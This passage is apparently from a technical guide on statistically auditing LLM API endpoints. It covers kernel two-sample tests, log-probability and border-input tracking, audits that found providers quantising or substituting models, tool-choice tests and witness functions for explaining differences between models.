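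Much of the gap between the results for small models and the 77.4% median could come from which models and changes were tested. The median covers several kinds of change and includes the two 70-billion-parameter models, where quantisation was easy to detect. For 8-bit quantisation alone, Gao and colleagues also found power below 20% for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. When they compared characters instead of tokens, they detected the 8-bit copy of Mistral 7B in only 15% of audits.

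The threshold could account for some of the rest. Cai and colleagues set it by shuffling completions between the samples instead of drawing fresh reference samples. If they shuffled across prompts and collected equal numbers of completions per prompt, the test would have been too conservative.

Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers to tell 8-bit models from the originals, using 10,000 answers from each version. Their accuracy was between 48% and 52% for every model, including Llama 70B, which is no better than guessing. This is surprising if the Hamming test can detect an 8-bit Llama 70B every time from 250 completions.

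The difference in method may explain some of this. A classifier trained on many different chat requests must rely on a pattern that holds across topics, while the Hamming test compares answers to the same prompt. The text given to the classifiers was also sampled at temperature 0.6, which makes it less varied. But the 8-bit copies that Gao and colleagues made may also have been unusually distorted, as their 4-bit copies were on code. Running both methods on the same pair of models would help settle this.

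An auditor who has the model's weights doesn't need to rely on either set of results, because they can measure a test's power on the same altered copies they use to tune it.

### Tests that use other information

Several later tests need fewer answers than MMD or detect smaller changes, but most need extra access. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference model's token probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the endpoint's own probabilities, and *DiFR* needs the random seed behind each answer. Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only text, but its prompts must be chosen very carefully.

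| Test | Needed from the endpoint | Reference | Endpoint output per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Hamming kernel | Text | Text from any source | 250 answers of up to 50 tokens |
| Rank-based | Text | Weights, run locally | 100 answers of up to 30 tokens |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | Earlier answers | 10 answers of 1 token |
| B3IT | Text at temperature 0 | Earlier answers | 15 answers of 1 token |
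| Token-DiFR | Text and the random seed | Weights, run locally | About 300 tokens |

The rank-based test reduces each answer to one number. The auditor runs the reference model over the answer and finds each token's rank, which is 1 for the token the model gave the highest probability, 2 for the next and so on. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The auditor also scores 100 answers from the reference model to the same prompt and records the endpoint answer's percentile among them. If the models are identical, the percentiles over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, which the auditor checks with a standard test.

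Zhu and colleagues gave each test 100 endpoint answers, with one answer to each of 100 prompts for the rank-based test and 10 answers to each of 10 prompts for MMD. They varied the share of answers from the altered model between 0 and 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A score of 1 would mean near-certain detection however few answers were altered, and a test that only raised false alarms would score 0.05.

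| Change | Rank-based | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompts (six cases) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank-based test did better in most cases, though its advantage for the 4-bit Llama model was tiny. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit quantisation. The rank-based test was also more sensitive to LoRA fine-tuning, in experiments that used a learning rate 100 times higher than the log-probability experiments did.

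Both tests used the same number of endpoint answers, but the rank-based test also used 10,000 answers from the reference model. MMD also had fewer than half as many endpoint answers as in the audits by Gao and colleagues. However, some of MMD's apparent detections may be false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues compared the same models on two types of graphics processor, MMD reported a difference 8% to 14% of the time, compared with 6% to 9% for the rank-based test. MMD's score of 0.16 for the 8-bit Llama model is therefore weak evidence that it can detect the change.

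Access to the reference model's probabilities doesn't guarantee a better test. Gao and colleagues tried several classical tests that compare how often each text occurs with how often the reference model predicts it will. The best one outperformed MMD with fewer than 1,000 completions but did worse with more. They could calculate probabilities only for the texts in the sample, which probably biased the results.

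If the endpoint returns probabilities, the auditor can detect much smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes sending the single letter "x" repeatedly and recording the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. The test compares each token's average log-probability between two periods and sets the threshold by shuffling the records between those periods.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. Many of the changes were deliberately tiny. They measured the tests' performance by the AUC, for which guessing would give 0.5. The AUC is the probability that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself.

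Log-probability tracking had an average AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for MMD. It detected a single step of full fine-tuning. Tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers removed about a thousandth of the weights, while MMD reached it only when they removed about half. At GPT-4.1 prices, collecting one answer per prompt every hour for a year would cost $0.14 for tracking and $146 for MMD. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

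A simpler test that compared accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions also outperformed MMD, with an AUC of 0.878 and a cost of about $332 a year. It sampled at temperature 0.1, where answers vary much less than at the temperature of 1 used for MMD.

B3IT extends this idea by looking for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and a change to the model raises the score of one by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a standard test would need more than 600,000 answers from each version to detect the change reliably. At temperature 0.001, the probability rises from 50% to 99.995%, so a few answers would be enough.

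Border inputs are prompts for which two or more first tokens tie as the model's most likely. Rounding in the hardware makes such ties fairly common. To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give different first tokens. The auditor then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and three more answers to each input at every check.

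On altered versions of nine models, this method gave an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best version of the MMD test reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. That version used temperature 0, which suggests that auditors looking for weight changes should lower the temperature, though they would then learn little about the less likely answers that customers see at temperature 1.

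B3IT is better suited to monitoring one endpoint over time than to checking it against published weights, because different hardware can break a tie differently. Both B3IT and log-probability tracking use only the first token, so they would miss a change that only made answers shorter. A test on whole completions could detect such a change.

An auditor who has the random seed can check an answer almost token by token. Token-DiFR, the output-based method in *DiFR*, runs the reference model with the endpoint's seed, so both should make the same random choices. When the models are the same, more than 98% of the tokens match. Where tokens differ, the test measures how far the endpoint's token fell short of the reference model's choice. It separated 4-bit models from the originals with an AUC above 0.999 using 300 tokens, whereas an MMD audit of 250 completions uses up to 12,500. The provider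 has to share the seed and use a known sampling method, unless the auditor tests at temperature 0.

### Results on newer models

The models in the original experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but the later comparisons include some newer ones. MMD's average AUC of 0.670 includes results for Gemma 3 1B and OLMo 2 7B as well as older models. The nine models in the B3IT experiments include Phi-4-mini and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. *DiFR* includes results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but doesn't compare them with MMD.

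These newer models are all small, and the experiments used short completions, so the results don't show how well MMD would detect a quantised copy of a much larger model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. An auditor can test this on an open-weight model by making a quantised copy, but only the developer can do so for a closed model.

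## What have tests of live model services found?

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the Hamming test on 31 endpoints, operated by nine companies, that served four of Meta's Llama models. The test detected differences between 11 of the endpoints and the weights Meta had published. Later audits have covered closed models, agents' choices of tools and changes over time. A rejection in any of these audits shows that an endpoint behaves differently from its reference, but not why.

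### The Llama audit of 2024

Gao and colleagues tested endpoints for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each in 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, from companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Perplexity and Together AI. They tested every endpoint with Wikipedia passages. For the two smaller models, they also used HumanEval's programming problems and UltraChat's chatbot requests. They requested a temperature of 1 and compared, character by character, 200 or 250 completions from each endpoint with the same number from the published weights. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the model.

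The overall significance level was 1% per endpoint. To make the verdicts less dependent on chance, Gao and colleagues repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected the null hypothesis. An audit with one set of prompts cost at most $0.93, and at the cheapest endpoint all three sets together cost less than $0.02.

With 31 faithful endpoints, a 1% error rate would produce about 0.3 failures on average, so chance can't explain 11. A pass is weaker evidence, because the simulated audits under the same rules usually missed an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, whichever prompts they used. Only two of the nine companies disclosed techniques that could change the answers: Fireworks AI cached them and Together AI quantised its models. (Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the authors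 shared no results with any provider before publication.)

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. To measure the size of the differences, Gao and colleagues estimated MMD² on the Wikipedia task from larger samples of 2,500 completions:

| Published Llama 3 8B compared with | MMD² |
|---|---|
| Perplexity's Llama 3 8B | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.04 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.04 |

Perplexity's version was about as far from Meta's weights, measured by MMD², as a model from another company would be. But this doesn't show that Perplexity had replaced the model, because very different changes can produce the same value.

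Sampling settings are another possible cause. Gao and colleagues suggest that Perplexity's answers simply varied less. One prompt had the models complete a citation for a book of interviews. Three sample answers from Perplexity all gave "St. Martin's Press, 1988", while the published weights produced "Pocket Books, 1981", "St. Martin's Press, 1990" and an answer with no publisher. A lower temperature would reduce variation without any change to the weights, as would a filter that removes unlikely tokens before sampling. The auditors asked for a temperature of 1 but couldn't check that the endpoint used it. Two years later, *API-TAIL* reported a short probe in which 6 of 36 endpoints seemed to ignore the temperature setting.

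Test results can also be affected by the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message before the model reads it. The standard template for Llama 3.1 included the current date, but the prompt token counts that the providers reported matched the Llama 3 template instead, so Gao and colleagues used that one for their reference samples. By October 2024, Together AI had switched to the template with the date. An auditor who compared Together AI's new answers with the reference samples from that summer could have found a difference even if the weights were the same.

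### Closed models from unofficial resellers

Outsiders can't run the weights of a closed model such as GPT-5, so an audit of a reseller has to use the developer's official endpoint as the reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for three "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They ran the test from Gao and colleagues at α = 0.05 on eight models, using up to four benchmarks for each.

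The test rejected 40 of 66 comparisons: 19 of 22 for one service, 14 for another and 7 for the third. If all three services had been faithful, it would have rejected about three in total.

To check the test itself, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three serving the claimed model and three serving substitutes. The test wrongly rejected the claimed model 4.67% of the time and missed the substitutes 18.67% of the time. That false rejection rate is too low for ordinary sampling noise to explain most of the 40 rejections. But the first three endpoints simply served the claimed model, so they don't show how often a reseller's own settings or added instructions would cause a rejection.

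Evidence of substitution came from a different method, LLMmap, which compares an endpoint's answers with a library of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a model other than the one advertised. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Even then, Zhang and colleagues treat the match as support for substitution and not as proof. (Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, also report silent substitutions, from an audit of ten commercial gateways that used trained classifiers.)

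Passing results also call for caution, because a model can pass on one task and still perform differently on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services on a set of competition mathematics problems, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through those services, compared with 84% through Google's own endpoint.

### Testing which tool a model picks

A hidden system prompt can change the wording of almost every answer. Wang and colleagues designed AgentProv to ignore such changes by comparing the tools a model picks, using the category kernel described earlier.

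The test has 20 templates, each with a request and several tools that could fulfil it. Some tools are everyday functions such as calendars and email, and others imitate servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. The program changes the order of the tools for every request so that a habit of choosing the first one isn't mistaken for a preference for a particular tool. The descriptions have similar lengths and structures for the same reason. With 50 samples per template, an audit takes 1,000 requests and typically costs less than $1.

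The statistic, MMD², is the sum of the squared differences in tool frequencies, divided by the square of the number of templates. Suppose that on one of 20 templates, which asks for a meeting to be scheduled, one model uses create_event 80% of the time and schedule_meeting 20% of the time, while another uses them 30% and 70% of the time. This template adds (0.5² + 0.5²)/20² = 0.00125 to MMD². Models from different families were typically about 0.0015 apart, so a large difference on one template can account for most of a typical distance. The test finds its threshold from 1,000 shuffles within templates.

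Wang and colleagues first tried AgentProv on 36 open-weight checkpoints with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It distinguished all 630 pairs and raised no false alarms when they compared each checkpoint with itself. The Hamming test on text had the same results, so the tool choices were no better than text at telling models apart. The number of samples per template mattered more than the number of templates. With 5 samples for each of 20 templates, AgentProv distinguished 66% of the pairs, but with 50 samples for each of 5 templates it distinguished 97%.

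The results were similar for nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6. The test detected a difference between the models in all 36 pairs and found none when it compared each model with itself. It also found no difference between each model on OpenAI's own endpoints and the same model on OpenRouter.

Wang and colleagues attribute these preferences to how developers train models to use tools, but one of their own checks casts some doubt on this. They replaced every tool name with a random neutral string and repeated the test on 12 models, and the test still separated all 66 pairs. Since the descriptions were closely matched, experience with particular tools could hardly have guided those choices. Part of the signal may be an arbitrary preference for some strings over others, which would still identify a model but has little to do with tool use.

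### How system prompts cause rejections

The advantage of tool choices appears in the experiment with added system prompts mentioned earlier. The weights stayed the same, and Wang and colleagues counted how many models each test rejected:

| Added system prompt | Hamming test on text | Tool choices |
|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
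| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Safety policy | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Instructions for an agent | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Over the first three prompts, the Hamming test on text rejected an unchanged model 67% of the time, while the test on tool choices did so 7% of the time (one rejection out of 15). Including the last two prompts, which Wang and colleagues report separately, leaves the text rate at 67% and raises the tool-choice rate to 11%, so the gap remains large. The agent instructions caused more problems than the other prompts, presumably because they told the model how to call tools.

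Ignoring the context also makes the tool-choice test less sensitive to some changes in the weights. AgentProv missed a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B that the Hamming test detected, although both tests detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. AgentProv also missed a simulated provider that answered half of the requests for GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

The two tests often disagreed on live services. Wang and colleagues compared nine open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter with copies of the models on their own computers. The Hamming test rejected eight of the nine, and the tool-choice test rejected two. To find out whether hidden instructions were responsible, they compared each provider's reported prompt-token count with their own count for the same message. The Hamming test rejected all five endpoints that reported extra tokens, while the tool-choice test rejected only the one with the most,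 25.

This fits the idea that hidden instructions cause false rejections in the text test, but three of the five endpoints reported just one extra token, which could be a stray formatting symbol rather than an instruction. The Hamming test also rejected three of the four endpoints with no extra tokens, so hidden instructions can't explain all its rejections. Some of these providers may have quantised the model, in which case the text test would be right and the tool-choice test wrong. Nobody can tell which test was right more often without knowing what the providers were running.

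In a wider scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, Wang and colleagues found that 44% reported token counts that didn't match the model's official chat template. Only nine of these always reported the same number of extra tokens. The others reported fewer tokens than expected or counts that varied, which suggests that providers often use their own versions of the template.

### Watching an endpoint over time

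An audit tests an endpoint at one moment. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stability Monitor, a system that repeats the comparison every few hours.

Each check sends 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts. The program turns the first token of each answer into a vector, computes the energy distance between the new and old answers to each prompt, and adds up the distances. Since energy distance is a form of MMD², this is a kernel test with a same-prompt kernel. The program gets a p-value by shuffling the new and old answers within each prompt. It converts each check's p-value into an e-value, which measures evidence as money does in the betting tests described earlier. When the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, the program records a change and uses the latest answers as its new baseline.

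Two details could raise the false alarm rate. Every check since the last change uses the same baseline, so the p-values are correlated, and if the baseline is unusual, all later checks will look slightly suspicious. The published formula also omits the usual +1 correction, so a p-value can be zero, which may count as unlimited evidence of a change. With 1,000 shuffles and a check every four hours, an unchanged endpoint would produce about two p-values of zero a year.

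To validate the monitor, Leshin and colleagues hosted a model themselves, checked it every hour and then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Checks until detection |
|---|---|
| Qwen model to Llama model | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3 0.6B | 1 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 14B | 1 |
| vLLM to Transformers (software that runs the model) | 1 |
| Temperature 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The monitor recorded one change each time and no false alarms, although it had checked the unchanged model only a few times before each switch. Running the same model in a different software library triggered the monitor just as quickly as replacing it with a model from another family, so the speed of detection does not indicate whether the weights have changed.

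The monitor has also compared companies that serve Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In November 2025 it recorded a change at nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint and none at Moonshot's own. Moonshot's result shows that the prompts and statistics don't raise constant alarms by themselves. DeepInfra is unlikely to have released a new model every few hours. It more plausibly spread requests over machines with different hardware or software, which Leshin and colleagues list as a possible source of instability.

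The differences between providers were also consistent. When Leshin and colleagues compared several providers of Kimi K2 over two days that month, each provider's answers were more similar to each other than to any other provider's. An auditor could therefore identify the provider from the answers alone, even though all of them claimed to serve the same model. With large enough samples, a strict test of equality would reject most pairs of providers.

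### Why an unchanged model can fail

Tests that compare categories instead of text can still be affected by such differences. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, and compare the frequencies with Pearson's chi-squared test. When they compared a model with itself under identical settings, the average p-value was between about 0.5 and 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They then made 26 changes to the settings while keeping the model the same.

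Even minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, often led to rejections for three of the four models. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed at least 69% of the audits under every minor change. Requiring answers in a particular format or style had larger effects, and DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits under any such requirement. Changes apparently affect a model's answers more when it is asked to pick a random number than when it is asked to schedule a meeting. Miao and colleagues conclude that a test using only an endpoint's answers can't by itself distinguish a substituted model from other changes to the service.

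Auditors also disagree about which changes matter. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) leaves out changes in temperature, decoding and reasoning effort, on the grounds that they earn the provider nothing extra when customers pay by the token. The Stability Monitor counts all of them, because any of them could break a customer's application.

An auditor can build tolerance into the null hypothesis by accepting a range of reasonable settings, as Gao and colleagues did with two precisions. *API-TAIL* accepts 16 to 19 settings per experiment, including different temperatures and penalties for repeated words. This tolerance lowers the test's power. With it, and using 200 requests, the Hamming test never detected a provider that replaced 10% of its answers. Part of that failure comes from the low share of replaced answers, since Cai and colleagues found the same test nearly powerless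 at 20% even without the tolerance.

### Using controls to find the cause

The simplest control is to run the whole procedure on two batches from the reference model, as described earlier. If this check rejects more often than the significance level allows, either the procedure is faulty or the reference is unstable, and the audit's own rejections are weak evidence that the model differs. *KBF* (2026) counts false alarms in this way. It also fixes which company on OpenRouter answers the requests and turns off fallback to other companies, so that a change of provider can't be mistaken for a change of model.

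A self-comparison can't reveal differences that arise only when someone else runs the model. To detect these, the auditor needs a control endpoint, which serves the claimed model through a service the auditor has good reason to trust. If an endpoint fails the test against a copy of the weights on the auditor's own computer, the auditor can test the developer's official endpoint against the same copy. If the official endpoint also fails, the first rejection is poor evidence of altered weights, and comparing the two endpoints directly would be more informative.

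*API-TAIL* describes an audit that falsely flagged a developer's own endpoint. The official endpoint for one Qwen model applied a repetition penalty that the plain weights don't. When the researchers calibrated their audit without such penalties, it flagged the endpoint 27% of the time. Including them reduced the rate to 3.5%.

With open weights, the auditor can also recreate a suspected cause. In the Perplexity case, the auditor could sample from Meta's weights at several lower temperatures and test each set of answers against the endpoint's. If the test detected no difference at 0.7, for example, a lower temperature would be enough to explain the endpoint's answers. This wouldn't prove that temperature was the cause, because other changes could produce similar answers and a small sample could hide a remaining difference.

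Some causes leave other traces that an auditor can check:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Different chat template | Compare the provider's count of prompt tokens with the official template's |
| Hidden instructions | Look for a constant surplus in the same count, especially a large one |
| Different decoding settings | Request temperatures of 0 and 1 and see whether the variety of answers changes |
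| Different software or hardware | Run the same weights with another library and measure how far the answers move |
| Different collection dates | Query the endpoint and the control over the same hours, then repeat on other days |

An audit's result can depend on when it is run, even if the provider makes no permanent change. Cai and colleagues note that a busy service might redirect requests to another version of a model, so an audit could pass at a quiet hour and fail at a busy one. Repeating the test at both times, and testing a control endpoint at the same times, would reveal this difference.

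Sometimes only the provider can explain why a service changed. In December 2025 the Stability Monitor recorded a change at Parasail, another company that serves open-weight models. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to a different hardware provider.

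## Which outputs differ, and how does a witness function find them?

A kernel test that rejects the null hypothesis gives the auditor a p-value and an estimate of MMD², but the auditor can't tell from these how the models' outputs differ. The witness function scores every output, with high scores for outputs more typical of the reference model and low scores for those more typical of the tested model. The auditor can then sort the outputs by score and read those at each end.

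### A score for every output

As explained earlier, the weights of the witness function point in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q, the difference between the two mean embeddings. Their overall length only changes the scale of the scores, so we can use the difference itself:

f(z) = ⟨μ_P − μ_Q, φ(z)⟩ = E[k(a, z)] − E[k(b, z)]

The second form follows because the inner product of an average feature list with φ(z) is an average of kernel values. With n outputs from the reference model and m from the tested model, the estimate is

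f̂(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(aᵢ, z) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(bⱼ, z)

An output's score is therefore its average similarity to the reference sample minus its average similarity to the tested sample. These are the scores for the six completions from the worked example:

| Completion | Similarity to Model A's answers | Similarity to Model B's answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes I can | 7/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| yes I will | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
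| yes we can | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| no I can | 4/9 | 7/9 | −1/3 |
| no we can | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| no I will | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

(Dividing by the MMD, √(2/3), gives the scores of about ±0.41 quoted earlier.)

Every answer beginning with "yes" scores 1/3 and every answer beginning with "no" scores −1/3. Splitting the Hamming kernel's score by position shows why. The token at position i contributes the difference between its frequencies at that position in the two samples, divided by the number of positions. "Yes" comes first in all of Model A's answers and none of Model B's, so it contributes (1 − 0)/3. The other words are equally common in both samples and contribute nothing. In a longer completion, an auditor could colour each token by its contribution to see which parts of the text distinguish the models. Scores from a Gaussian kernel on embeddings can't be split by token in this way.

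The scores also add up to the test statistic. The average score of the reference sample is the average similarity within that sample minus the average similarity between the samples. The average score of the tested sample is the between-sample similarity minus the similarity within the tested sample. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

(1/n) Σᵢ f̂(aᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ f̂(bⱼ) = MMD²_b

which is the biased estimate. In the example it is 1/3 − (−1/3) = 2/3, as before.

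### Leaving out an output's similarity to itself

The scores in the table include each completion's comparison with itself. If we leave out these self-comparisons, the score for "yes I can" falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and the scores for Model A's other two answers each fall to 1/6. Model B's scores move towards zero by the same amounts. The difference between the two models' average scores is then 10/27, which is the unbiased estimate of MMD².

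If a reference output has a similarity of 1 with itself, including the self-comparison adds (1 − s)/n to its score, where s is its average similarity to the other reference outputs. The effect is largest for outputs that resemble no others, so it pushes them towards the ends of the list. In the extreme case of a one-hot kernel with no repeated texts, every reference output scores 1/n and every tested output scores −1/m. These scores separate the samples perfectly even when the models are identical, whereas without self-comparisons every score would be zero.

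With 250 outputs per sample, the addition is at most 0.004. But if the auditor scores each prompt separately and has only ten completions from each model, the addition can reach 0.1, which may be larger than the real difference.

### From scores to a hypothesis

Even with self-comparisons removed, looking for a difference and testing it on the same outputs can produce false positives. Suppose two identical models have 100 independent habits, such as apologising or using a list, and each habit appears in 20% of answers. With 250 answers from each model, the largest of the 100 gaps between their rates will be about 10 percentage points. Tested on its own, a gap of that size has a p-value of about 0.006, so an auditor who noticed it and tested it on the same answers would think it was real. In fresh answers the gap would average zero. The witness function makes this problem worse because it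 combines all the chance gaps in the kernel's features into one score.

A procedure that avoids this is:

1. Run the permutation test on all the outputs with a kernel fixed in advance. If it finds no difference, stop, because some outputs always have the highest and lowest scores.
2. Divide the outputs into two halves. Compute the witness function from one half and score the other, then swap the halves so that every output has a score.
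3. Read the outputs at both ends, along with some chosen at random for comparison.
4. Calculate how much each prompt contributes to MMD².
5. Write down a hypothesis that a person could check against a single answer, such as "the tested model opens with a disclaimer more often".
6. Collect fresh outputs, label them without knowing which model wrote them, and test the hypothesis.

The lowest-scoring outputs are examples of what the tested model has started doing, and the highest-scoring outputs are examples of what it has stopped doing. An auditor who read only the lowest-scoring outputs could easily miss that the tested model no longer tells people to see a doctor.

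The swapped scores from step 2 can guide an auditor's reading, but they depend on one another, so the usual methods don't give a valid p-value from them. The p-value for the hypothesis comes from step 6. If the tested model opens with a disclaimer 20% of the time and the reference model 10%, 250 fresh answers from each will detect the difference about 88% of the time at α = 0.05. An auditor who checks several hypotheses also needs to correct for the number of tests.

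If the hypothesis is about prompts in general, the fresh outputs should come from new prompts. The witness function from a same-prompt kernel can't be used to test the hypothesis on these outputs because it gives every answer to a new prompt a score of zero, but a hypothesis stated in words can still be tested on them.

### Which prompts contribute most

With a same-prompt kernel, MMD² is a sum of one term per prompt, so the auditor can rank prompts by their contributions. Wang and colleagues use this breakdown in AgentProv to see which tool-choice templates led to a rejection. They treat it as descriptive, since it plays no part in the test's decision.

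Some contributions to MMD² are large by chance. In the earlier example with 20 templates, a change in how often the model used two calendar tools added 0.00125 to MMD². With 50 samples per template, two identical models would add about 0.00005 on that template, so the change stands out. Prompts with very varied answers are noisier and can rank at the top even if the models agree on them. The unbiased estimate for each prompt removes the average effect of this noise but not its spread.

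The auditor can test whether a single prompt differs by dividing its contribution by the standard deviation of that contribution across the within-prompt shuffles. The largest such ratio across prompts in each shuffle shows how high the top ratio gets by chance. If the auditor flags only prompts whose real ratio exceeds 95% of these maxima, the chance of wrongly flagging any prompt is about 5%.

The per-prompt breakdown of MMD² doesn't show the direction of a change, so it works best alongside the witness function. For the two invented models with opposite refusal rates, the medication and lock questions contribute equally to MMD². When the witness function is computed separately for each prompt, a refusal scores −0.4 on the medication question and +0.4 on the lock question, which shows that the tested model has become more cautious about medication and less cautious about locks.

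### What the witness found in generated digits

In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015) used the witness function to find where a statistical model misrepresents its data. They compared the data with samples from the fitted model and looked at the function's peaks and troughs. At each point, they subtracted the average kernel similarity to the data from the average similarity to the model's samples, so peaks mark what the model produces too often.

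Lloyd and Ghahramani first fitted a normal distribution to 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light. The test rejected the fit with p < 0.001. The witness had a trough in the centre and a peak on either side, which meant that the fitted curve was too wide. They then refitted the curve without the two outliers and tested it against all 66 measurements. The p-value rose to about 0.5, although the new curve fitted the outliers very badly. The test missed them because they were only two of the 66 measurements.

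They also tested two kinds of neural network that generate handwritten digits. For each digit, they reduced the images to two dimensions with principal component analysis, computed the witness function and looked at the images nearest its extremes. The simpler network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, failed the test on every digit with p < 0.001. To check that the result wasn't specific to one trained network, they trained 1,500 of them and took one sample from each. The images near the witness function's peaks showed consistent mistakes, such as a 5 where the network should have drawn an 8.

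The second network, a deep belief network, made almost no such mistakes. But some of the digits near the witness function's peaks looked "ghosted", with strokes that faded in and out, while those near the troughs didn't. Random samples from these networks look like ordinary digits, so the witness function revealed a flaw that people would probably miss at a glance.

The ghosting is still only a hypothesis about how the outputs differ. The kernel compared two numbers per image, and a person noticed the fading when looking at the full images. The fading may have caused the high scores, or it may be common among images that scored highly for another reason. Counting faded digits in new samples would show whether the network produces more of them. With text, a reader can similarly attribute high scores to the tone of the answers when the cause was their length.

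### Choosing where to compare the models

*Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power* (Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues, 2016) argues that the peaks of the witness function are not always the best places to look. It points out that the function can't be plotted in many dimensions and that its height ignores noise. A point where the function is high may still be poor evidence if similarity to that point varies a great deal between outputs.

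Their test evaluates the witness at a few chosen points, called test locations. With a single location v and n outputs from each model, the statistic is

n · f̂(v)²/s²

where s² is the variance of k(a, v) − k(b, v) over pairs of outputs. Half the data serves to find the location that maximises this statistic, and the other half to run the test. If the models are identical, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, so the test needs no shuffling. With several locations, the formula uses their covariance matrix, which discourages placing two locations close together.

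One experiment compared groups of papers from the NIPS machine-learning conference, representing each paper by how often it used each of 2,000 nouns. At α = 0.01, the test with one learned location had a power of 95% to 100% in five comparisons between fields, about the same as a full MMD test (88% to 100%). With random locations, its power was 3% to 77%.

The learned location is a list of 2,000 word weights, so Jitkrittum and colleagues could read off the largest. When they compared papers on Bayesian inference with papers on neuroscience, the stems most often in the top five were "spike", "markov", "cortex", "dropout", "recurr", "iii" and "gibb". Most of these clearly belong to one field or the other, though "iii" looks like noise. The ranking ignored the sign of the weights, so readers have to know already that "cortex" belongs to neuroscience. In a second experiment, on photographs of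 faces with positive and negative expressions, the average learned location emphasised the nose, the upper lip and the smile lines.

Learned locations are easy to interpret in word counts and small photographs because each coordinate has a meaning. In a modern text embedding, a location is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any text. An auditor could restrict the search to completions in the training half, so that every location is a readable answer. *Semiparametric Efficient Test for Interpretable Distributional Treatment Effects*, from 2026, extends learned locations to treatment effects.

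### Learning the witness itself

In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) base the whole test on one learned function, the witness h. They learn h from half the outputs and use it to score the rest. The test statistic is the difference between the two models' average scores. The program scores each of the remaining outputs once and then shuffles the scores, which takes much less computation than summing pairwise similarities for every shuffle.

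The best function for this test maximises the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With a kernel, its weights are

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_P − μ_Q)

where Σ is the covariance of the features in the two samples, scaled for their sizes. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight on features that vary a lot within each model. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable, and as λ grows the result approaches the ordinary MMD witness.

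Splitting the data reduces a test's power, as it does when tuning a kernel. When Kübler and colleagues fixed the kernel in advance, tests that used all the data were more powerful than the witness tests. When they had to choose among ten bandwidths, the witness tests usually did better than a split MMD test. The witness tests also did better than a deep kernel on simulated clusters and particle-physics data, two benchmarks that the deep kernel's developers had used to argue for learning a kernel instead of a single function.

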